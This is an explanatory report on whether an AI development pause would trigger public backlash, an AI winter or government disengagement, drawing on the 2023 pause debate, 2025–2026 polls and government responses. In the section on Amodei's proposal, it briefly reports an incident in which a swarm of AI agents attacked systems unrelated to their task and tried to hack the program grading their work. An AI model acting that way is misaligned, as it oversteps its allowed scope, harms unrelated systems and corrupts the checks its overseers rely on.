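# Would an AI pause cause a public backlash or an AI winter? Evidence from opinion, past funding collapses and other technology slowdowns

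## What a pause is and what side effects people predict

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to some defined part of AI development, usually the training of models more capable than those already in use. The proposal became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop such training for six months. The companies continued, and by December 2026 no government had paused the development of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

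Supporters of a pause want time for researchers and governments to make AI safer. Much of the argument against a pause concerns its side effects. The public might turn against whoever imposed it. Investors might withdraw their money and stay away for years. Governments might use the time to write rules, or decide that the problem had gone away. Nobody has tried a large-scale AI pause, so the evidence comes from polls, smaller halts and slowdowns in AI, earlier collapses of AI funding, and other technologies that governments or scientists have stopped.

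A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of development without a full stop. A moratorium is a pause imposed by a law, a regulator, a funder or a formal agreement. Officials can also create a de facto moratorium by withholding approvals, even if no law orders a halt. People in the industry take these differences seriously. In July 2026, staff from rival AI companies jointly asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" AI, but Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the many signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown plan that would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside the leading companies and that asks governments to regulate and to coordinate with one another, as Huamani reported in *Divisions emerge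 in the tech industry* (2026). Polls about a "pause" do not measure support for a plan like this.

### Halting training, deployment or construction

What ordinary people notice about a pause depends on which activity stops. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Engineers spent the two weeks securing the research systems and extending the monitoring of models. Afterwards, the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. Customers lost nothing they had been using, because the halt affected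 models that had not yet been released.

Two months earlier, the US government had halted deployment of two AI models, and customers were affected the same day. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both off for everyone but left its older models running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). It was less strict with OpenAI's next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a request to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, so most users had to wait for the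 new model but kept access to existing ones.

A halt to data center construction takes effect more slowly than either. Companies can keep training and selling models with the chips they already own, but they lose the extra capacity they were counting on in later years. The early costs fall on builders, landowners, lenders and towns that expected the tax revenue, though neighbors who didn't want the data center may welcome the halt.

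### What would count as a backlash, a winter or a catch-up

A backlash is organized or measurable public opposition, and its target matters a lot. People can turn against the pause itself. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the June restrictions as a departure from the president's strategy for winning the AI race. That was a dispute among political allies, so it is weak evidence of what voters think. People can also turn against the advocates of caution. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece on Amodei's warnings, claims in its headline that his "doomsday fears" conveniently crush his competitors. Or people can turn against AI. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Amodei responded to critics who said his talk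 of lost jobs and concentrated power had stoked public hostility to the technology.

Hostility to AI is different from hostility to a pause, and may make a pause easier to pass, though commentators often conflate the two. Knowing whether people support a pause also doesn't tell us its salience, meaning how much the issue matters to them when they vote or rank problems. A large majority can favor a measure in a survey and never punish a politician for ignoring it.

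An AI winter is a period of years in which funding, hiring and confidence in AI fall sharply together, as happened in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. A bad month for technology shares is not an AI winter, nor is a fall in funding that reverses within a year. The money most exposed today is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon that build their own data centers. Neoclouds, smaller and often heavily indebted companies that rent out AI computing power, are less able to wait out a halt.

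The two government outcomes to look for are catch-up and disengagement. Catch-up means that a government uses the pause to create rules, expertise or oversight that it lacked, which can show up as a new statute, a staffed agency or an inspection regime. Disengagement means that it loses interest in the technology's risks during or after the pause, which can show up as lapsed bills, shrinking budgets and canceled hearings.

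### The predictions and the replies to them

Most of the predictions about side effects developed in 2023, in arguments among people who already thought AI was dangerous. That year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization that promotes evidence-based philanthropy, hosted a written debate on whether to pause. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarizes the debate and sorts the positions into five: a simple pause of fixed length, a pause timed for just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause that lasts until a regulator is in place, a total stop, and no pause. The organizers could find nobody to defend the six-month pause requested in the open letter. Most people expected the companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big models anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so AI capabilities would jump suddenly when it ended, a problem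 known as compute overhang.

Nora Belrose opposed a pause, arguing against the kind she thought governments would realistically adopt. She assumed it would bind only some countries and leave chip development unrestricted. If chips double in performance for their price every two and a half years, a ten-year pause would end with hardware sixteen times better for its price, available to whoever trains first. She predicted that the researchers least worried about safety would move abroad and that governments outside the agreement would try to attract the investment. In the pausing countries, as Alexander quotes her, lifting the pause would become "a highly politicized culture war issue" with little connection to safety research. She therefore expected AI funding to shrink in those countries and continue elsewhere.

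David Manheim, who favored pausing until a regulator existed, answered by citing treaties that worked tolerably well, including limits on nuclear arms, the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the bans on human cloning. He thought most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. This is a fair answer to the claim that countries cannot cooperate, but a weaker one to Belrose's scenario, in which one country or a few stop alone. Manheim concluded that the two sides differed mainly in what they expected to happen, and hardly at all in their values. Those who expected AI systems to behave as intended saw only disadvantages in stopping.

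Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a pause but worried that a partial one could backfire. (He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) His *We're Not Ready* (2023) describes an ideal pause, a global halt that covers investment, algorithms and the building of advanced chips, and the partial versions that campaigning might produce instead. He thought a US law against training runs above a set amount of computing power would probably be good with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first, because other countries would see how seriously Americans took the threat. But he called it "a bad thing" if a president did this by executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn, with patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms. Such a pause could leave the public feeling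 that its advocates had "cried wolf", and development might then run much faster than if nobody had paused. He held both judgments with low confidence.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that any willingness to pause will achieve much more later, when AI has spectacular abilities and the evidence of danger is plain. On his view, an early pause, especially a voluntary one, may use up the political will needed for a later one.

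Advocates of an early pause think that pausing once makes it easier to pause again. The government would already have the monitoring, the legal powers and some experience, and citizens who had believed that nobody could stop the technology would have seen somebody do it. Skeptics point out that health officials learned a great deal from the Covid restrictions of 2020, yet many people would now resist a repeat. The comparison suggests that a first halt helps a second one only if people look back on it as fair and worthwhile. Past halts in other fields offer at least a partial test of this.

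Matthew Barnett doubted that a pause would end on schedule. Some past moratoriums were soon lifted, among them the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Others became lasting bans. The nuclear powers suspended tests in 1958 and banned most of them by treaty in 1963, and many countries have kept their bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes. Barnett put the chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10 and 50 percent. He argued that if a company must prove a new system safe before the pause ends, and no one knows how to prove that, officials will keep extending the pause.

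Manheim granted that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe a rule would last long once everyone agreed it was pointless. Alexander expected a ban to become unenforceable once people could train a powerful model on a laptop. He was not fully reassured, because California has stopped most house building without a police state. Barnett's second class is also hard to apply to AI, because AI companies have a great many paying customers. Human cloning and nuclear tests in the atmosphere had almost none, so few people had a reason to press for their return.

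Other predictions concern the campaign for a pause more than the pause itself. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab warned during the 2023 debate that public pressure would make companies work on looking good instead of doing good. Ezra Klein, a journalist at The New York Times, told 80,000 Hours that "we're going to slow you down" is a weak political position. He thought campaigners could win by demanding that companies meet some standard before release, such as being able to explain how a system reaches its answers, and that this would also slow them down. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, took nearly the opposite view. She argued that the public in most Western countries already dislikes AI and wants to stop it, so activists had been wrong to focus on companies and officials. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Elmore was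 describing public opinion and Klein was judging which demand could succeed politically.

One reader who replied to Karnofsky went further and argued that moral stigma against AI researchers, funders and suppliers could shut the industry down without any law, potentially for decades, and without the loopholes of formal regulation. Another reader objected that the companies were already too powerful for that. The first answered that the companies amounted to a few thousand people and that hardly anyone would miss them. It was more plausible in 2023 than it is now that hardly anyone would miss them, since by June 2026 Anthropic could describe Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A third reader accepted that stigma might work but worried that AI could end up like nuclear fission, with no way to end the public's alarm if the technology later proved safe.

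The argument against all these forecasts of anger is that a pause in training would provoke very little. Unlike lockdowns, which closed schools and shops, a training halt would leave every existing chatbot running, and most people would know of it only from the news. OpenAI's two-week pause in August fits this argument, although a brief pause that a company chooses for itself is a weak test. The best reply is that a broader pause would affect people directly. Alexander expected public support to vanish once a ban interfered with people's laptops or gaming machines. Another of Karnofsky's readers made the same point about money, saying that a halt of ten years or more that included hardware could effectively dismantle the chip designer Nvidia, with heavy job losses and a large fall in the stock market. Employees and savers would then notice the pause even if it had not affected them as users.

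### What an earlier halt can show

Past halts can help with these disputes if the comparison accounts for how they differ from an AI pause in who imposed them, how they were imposed and who bore the losses. Scientists who stop their own experiments have nobody else to resent, whereas an order from a president gives opponents someone to blame. In June 2026 Anthropic supported the government's power to block unsafe models but objected that officials had used it without a transparent process in law. A loss that falls on a few companies or one region produces organized lobbying, while a small loss to millions of users may produce only grumbling.

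A halt is harder to sustain if rivals continue, since each month of foreign progress strengthens the case for ending it. China has given little sign of joining one. It called the American companies' proposals of September 2026 a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Past halts also differed in whether the technology was already in wide use or still in the laboratory. AI is both, since existing models have hundreds of millions of users and the next ones have none. A halt to training therefore resembles the laboratory cases, while a halt to deployment resembles withdrawing a product.

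A past case that closely matches an AI pause can show that a reaction is possible and what caused it, but not how likely that reaction would be to an AI pause. People remember few halts, and those tend to be the ones that caused trouble. Most also followed an accident or a scare, which itself changes public opinion and investment, so some of a halt's apparent effect may come from whatever prompted it.

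## What polls say about slowing AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most support a pause when pollsters ask about one. It is harder to know how long that support would last once a pause began, because pollsters have only been able to ask about a hypothetical one.

In the best recent poll, 64% of adults said AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly." The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for the poll from September 24 to 28, 2026. They drew respondents from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection instead of taking volunteers, and the margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points.

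Many of these people had probably heard the case against slowing down. Amodei had proposed his slowdown plan that same month, and President Trump has opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the AP's story on the poll, reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, compared with only about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to give up one to get another. The slightly under half who gave competing with China a high rating are also a large audience for opponents of a pause, and Republicans care more about that competition than Democrats do.

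### Slower, paused or banned

CBS News published a poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on September 18, a week before the AP's interviews began. Its main finding was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but there was also optimism about what AI could do for science.

Other pollsters have found that about two-thirds of Americans favor a pause. In the summer of 2025, the survey company Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Sixty-seven percent favored the idea, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under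 two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute has a stake in the result because it organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but its figure is close to Verasight's.

Nearly three-quarters of the institute's respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares add to well over 100%, so many people must have endorsed both policies, even though one lets development continue and the other stops it. They were probably using both questions to call for more caution. Someone who would choose "slower" from a list may also accept a temporary pause when it is the only proposal offered. The details of a pause probably had little influence on the answers. If Barnett is right that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, a pause on the institute's terms could last for decades, and probably few of the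 people who said yes had that in mind.

Support for outright bans is just as hard to interpret. *Public opinion on AI safety* summarizes AIMS, a survey of American attitudes that the nonprofit Sentience Institute began in 2021. In 2023, 63% of respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. But only 49% thought AI was developing too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, and 30% thought the pace was fine. Apparently more people wanted to ban such AI than objected to the pace of development. Many of them had only a vague idea of what they were banning. One in ten thought ChatGPT was sentient, and the median guess was that AI would have "general intelligence" within two years.

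The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter provides the best test of how wording affects poll answers, because pollsters asked about it in several ways within a month. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". In the question, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", but gave no opposing argument. Support was 69% and opposition 13%.

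YouGov then gave three versions of the question to separate groups of people. Support for the pause was 58% with no mention of the letter, 61% with the letter's argument, and 60% when opponents were also mentioned, so the wording made little difference here. But support on essentially the same question fell from 69% to 61% within two weeks, a bigger gap than any between the three versions. Who happened to answer, or how YouGov ran the two surveys, may have mattered more than the information in the question.

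Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version of the question later that April. This version said only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and it included the view of other leaders who disagreed. Support was 51% and opposition was 25%. The group thought the neutral framing might explain the lower support, but 20% of its respondents gave a neutral answer, and some of them might have backed the pause if they had to choose a side. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version, which is a more robust result than any single percentage.

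### Why the figures do not form a trend

Pollsters asked about the pace of AI several times in 2026. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports the result of a Fox News poll from January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a February survey, and YouGov (2026) asked in May.

| Pollster and date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
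|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Opinion may have changed, but the five polls in the table can't show it. Alarm appears to rise for three years and then ease over the summer of 2026, but much of that pattern comes from differences in how many people answered "not sure". Excluding the undecided, 75% of Pew's respondents said "too quickly" in February, which is higher than YouGov's figure for May. The same adjustment raises the 2023 figure to 60%, about what Fox News found in January 2026. The pollsters also recruit people differently, and some ask about AI in general while the AP asks about AI in the US.

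Two pollsters that repeated their questions found growing concern about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in April 2025 and again in March 2026 whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and the share answering no rose from 69% to 74%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, compared with 19% in late 2024.

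Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024, so not every series shows a steady decline. On balance, though, people have become more hostile to AI over the past year or two. None of these repeated questions is about a pause, so the answers measure a backlash against AI and are only indirect evidence of how people would feel about stopping it.

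People were also using AI more as their opinion of it worsened. Quinnipiac University found that over the same eleven months, the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%. More people might therefore notice a halt that reached existing services. But using AI doesn't seem to make people comfortable with it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all respondents, so some of the people with the most to lose from a halt also have reasons to want one.

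### Questions that attach a cost

Support for a pause is stronger evidence if respondents have considered the downsides. Several pollsters have tried to include these in their questions. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to take their time and avoid errors, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted speed, even if it led to mistakes. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that eight in 10 chose the careful approach. Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 59% chose strict regulation while 25% chose minimal.

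These large margins count against the idea that Americans would drop their caution as soon as somebody mentioned China or innovation. But the choices were lopsided, since few people will defend making mistakes or oppose being careful. Fox implied that the US might lose its lead by being cautious but didn't say that it would, so respondents could easily assume that a careful US would stay ahead anyway. Harris asked what companies should do, but didn't ask whether the government should stop them.

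The drawbacks mentioned in these questions also affect the nation as a whole. None of the three pollsters asked people whether they would give up a chatbot they used at work, or accept a fall in their retirement savings. Higher household bills can be decisive in related disputes. In one poll that RealClearPolling describes, only 12% of respondents would support a data center that raised monthly energy prices by $50. That cost comes from building AI, so it helps the case for a halt. Opponents of a pause would try to turn people against it by naming the jobs and savings it put at risk.

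### How much voters care

The evidence is weakest on salience, or how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. Voters also put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. The urgency figures are high for a technical subject, but a voter can call AI urgent and still vote based on grocery prices. Pollsters would have to make people choose between the issues to learn which matters more to their vote.

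In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 72% of respondents said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Other polls found majorities for a pause at almost the same time, so a person could support a six-month halt to AI research while rarely thinking about it.

People have surely become more concerned since then, but it's unclear by how much because later surveys used different questions. The Rethink result is still a useful warning that majority support can be weak. If most supporters of a pause care little about it, a government would lose few votes by lifting one early. It would also lose few by imposing one, as long as the pause didn't affect people's lives.

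Neither party has yet gained a clear advantage on AI. In the AP poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Voters who want AI to slow down therefore have no obvious party to reward. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, called the lack of polarization "particularly striking", given how much the parties disagree on almost everything else. He thought either party could benefit if it persuaded the public that it had the right approach.

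There are some signs that opinion on slowing AI could become more partisan. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause. In May 2026, YouGov found Democrats nine points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast, and in September the gap in the AP poll was 22 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious that same month. By then, company leaders and the president were arguing over a slowdown, and voters often follow politicians they like. The polls used different questions and methods, so some of the widening may not be real. Still, Belrose's forecast that a pause would turn into a culture war looks more plausible than it did in 2023. The best evidence against it is that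 a narrow majority of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast after Trump came out against a slowdown.

### An experiment on what moves opinion

Few researchers have tested what makes people more or less likely to support a halt. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports three studies of how voters react when political parties use AI, carried out before the 2024 election with more than 7,600 American respondents. Support for banning AI was one of the reactions measured.

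In June 2024, researchers randomly divided 1,985 people into four groups of about 500. One group learned how campaigns use AI to deceive voters, for example with fake recordings of a candidate. The second learned how campaigns use it to run internal operations, the third learned how they use it to reach voters, and the fourth, a control group, got no information. People who had learned about deception became more supportive of strict regulation, including a ban on AI development. Because the groups were assigned at random, the information must have caused the change.

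People seem to have taken one disturbing use of AI, fake campaign videos, as a reason to ban all AI development. A real accident would presumably affect opinion more than a short description on a screen. A pause that followed an accident might therefore begin with more support than today's polls show, then lose some of it as the memory faded. The experiment measured opinion right after people had read the material, so it can't show how quickly support would fade.

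The researchers then tested whether voters would punish the politicians responsible. In a further sample of 4,451 people, split about equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, they told some that one of the parties had used AI deceptively. Favorability toward the accused party did not fall significantly, even among its opponents. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that public disapproval gives parties little reason to behave better. Disapproval may also give parties little reason to keep a pause going, since the people in these studies wanted AI restricted but did not hold its misuse against a party.

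### Opinion outside the United States

Almost all the polling on a pause is American. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from many countries by a research organization that studies AI policy, found general support for careful management, regulation and international governance of AI. Trust in technology companies to govern themselves was low to middling, and trust in governments was often not high either. Trust matters for a pause because a government would have to persuade people that the danger was real and that it would know when to end it. Most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to replace their own jobs in the next few years, so if officials justified a pause by the threat to jobs, many workers might think it protected other people's jobs.

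In Britain, at least one AI policy could become a partisan issue. *UK Compass*, a survey of public opinion on AI, asked people in Britain about six policy trade-offs. They were closely divided on only one, whether the National Health Service should share patient data with technology companies to improve its services. The two sides were seven points apart. Voters who had stayed with the governing Labour Party tended to support sharing, while those who had left tended to oppose it and felt more strongly. *UK Compass* warns that Labour could lose the support of a broad coalition if the issue became a matter of identity. A pause could split a governing party's voters in the same way if opponents of the pause cared more than supporters.

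China matters most to the argument about falling behind, and the evidence on Chinese opinion is poor. Ipsos surveys people in many countries on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) charts the answers from 2022 to 2025. Chinese respondents have been among the most positive. But Ipsos reaches people in China online, and they are more urban and better educated than the general population. People can also like AI products and still want a halt to the training of more powerful ones, as some American users do. Even a reliable poll would be little help in predicting what the Chinese government would do, since it doesn't have to win an election.

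### What support before a pause can predict

A US government that announced a pause on training frontier models would probably start with more supporters than opponents. Verasight found that 36% of respondents strongly favored a pause, 31% somewhat favored one, and only 5% were strongly opposed. These figures suggest that a large part of the public would have to change its mind before a majority opposed a pause. Even if every undecided person and half of those somewhat in favor turned against it, the country would be almost evenly split.

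A pause could cause a public backlash. Most of the lukewarm supporters have never had to weigh a pause against something they would miss. Support can also fall before a measure takes effect, as it did with the US ban on TikTok. The 5% who strongly oppose a pause today don't include the people who would come to oppose it after losing a job or an investment. These new opponents would be few at first, but they would have more reason to organize than the much larger number who mildly approved.

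Public support for a halt to training would probably last at least some months, because people would keep the tools they already use, which is roughly what they imagined when they answered the polls. A halt to deployment would take away tools they rely on, and existing polls are close to useless for predicting how they would react. For a pause of several years, stated support matters less than whether the political parties come to disagree about it and whether people still believe in the danger that justified it.

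## How governments responded to calls to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

Prominent figures in AI have called for slower development twice, in the open letter of March 2023 and in an essay Dario Amodei published in September 2026. No government halted or slowed AI development in response, but officials paid much more attention to AI's risks in the months after each call. The US government lost most of that interest less than two years after the 2023 letter.

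### After the 2023 letter

The signers wanted the six-month pause to cover systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. They also asked for new AI regulators, outside audits and legal liability for harm, and governments took up some of these requests.

In June 2023 the British government put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge of a taskforce on frontier AI, two months after he argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". On October 30, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the US, agreed to a declaration on AI's potential to cause catastrophic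 harm. Britain and the US each set up a government institute to test new models.

It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to this, because officials had several reasons to act. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a week earlier, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Officials would probably have done much of this without the letter. Hogarth's appointment suggests that people who wanted AI to slow down had gained some influence, but the government asked his taskforce to study advanced models, not to slow their development.

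Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order soon after taking office in January 2025 and told federal agencies to plan for American dominance in AI, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Karnofsky had worried in 2023 that a later president could revoke an executive order in this way. In February 2025 France hosted a successor to the Bletchley meeting, called it the AI Action Summit and put more emphasis on investment. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and neither the US nor Britain signed the final declaration. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

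The letter accounts for even less of this turn away from safety. No pause had taken place that people could resent. Republicans had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order because they thought it held back innovation, and they won the election. France under President Emmanuel Macron and Britain under a new Labour government also turned toward attracting investment. The disasters that some of the signers feared had not happened by then, so skeptics could accuse them of raising a false alarm, but there is little evidence that this changed any government's policy.

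The Trump administration kept some work on AI safety. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 favored removing regulations. However, *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, also lists evaluations of AI systems, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. The American safety institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In both countries, the staffed institutes outlasted Biden's order.

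### Lawmakers were already at work

Several AI safety laws and bills came before Amodei's call in September 2026, so it cannot have caused them. California's governor signed a law on frontier AI in September 2025, New York's governor signed one that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill required independent audits and incident reports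 from the largest developers and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Two days before Amodei's essay appeared, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill and might introduce it within about a week.

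The Trump administration also intervened, but it had few legal tools. In June 2026 the president signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. Officials used export controls to restrict Anthropic that month because, as Garekar notes, the US had no AI-specific safety laws.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei wrote that two developments had persuaded him AI was moving too fast. The first was that, since roughly that summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm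 could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much as some bank supervisors sit alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify both sides' compliance.

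Amodei proposed pacing AI development, which he wrote "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wrote that the 2023 proposal had "made little sense back then" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models were different, and that researchers could greatly reduce the risk with even an extra year or two. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The reaction to his plan therefore shows how politicians respond to a mild slowdown proposed by the industry. A compulsory pause would probably have met more resistance.

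Three other lab heads agreed with Amodei the same day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated support. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Many of their employees already wanted something similar, and 1,134 people at the leading labs had signed the July letter on pacing. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, remained opposed and dismissed the risks as overblown.

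Some supporters of tougher rules distrusted the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

### Trump's answer and the argument about China

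When reporters asked Trump about the proposal on September 13, he said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also said "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The next day he phoned Huang at a conference and called the concerns a hoax. Stanciuc reports that he had already dismissed fears of human extinction on September 10, so his position was not simply a reaction to Amodei.

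House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He added that Congress would lose the race if it rushed to regulate in an emergency session. But he also wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and called the issue a top priority for Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, argued for acting immediately to slow development, as the chief executives had suggested. Superville and Tang note that neither man offered concrete steps.

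The argument about China assumes that whoever builds the most capable AI will gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage, and that China would continue if the US slowed down. Amodei accepts much of this, and he rejects a pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks the US can slow down and stay ahead if the leading companies in democracies act together and the US government keeps its export controls on China.

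Whether he is right depends partly on the size of the lead. If China is six months behind, American companies can't take an extra year or two without losing their lead, unless China also slows down or export controls hold it back. Some chips may be getting past those controls. In December 2026, members of Congress from both parties questioned Huang about whether Nvidia chips had reached China through the company Megaspeed, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Huang said he had not known of any diversion.

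The other option is for both countries to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, thought Chinese researchers would reach the same conclusions about the danger and that it "should be easy to cooperate". That seems too optimistic, given that China dismissed the American proposals as a "Cold War tactic". But after Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised. A hotline wouldn't slow AI development, though it could help each country find out about accidents in the other.

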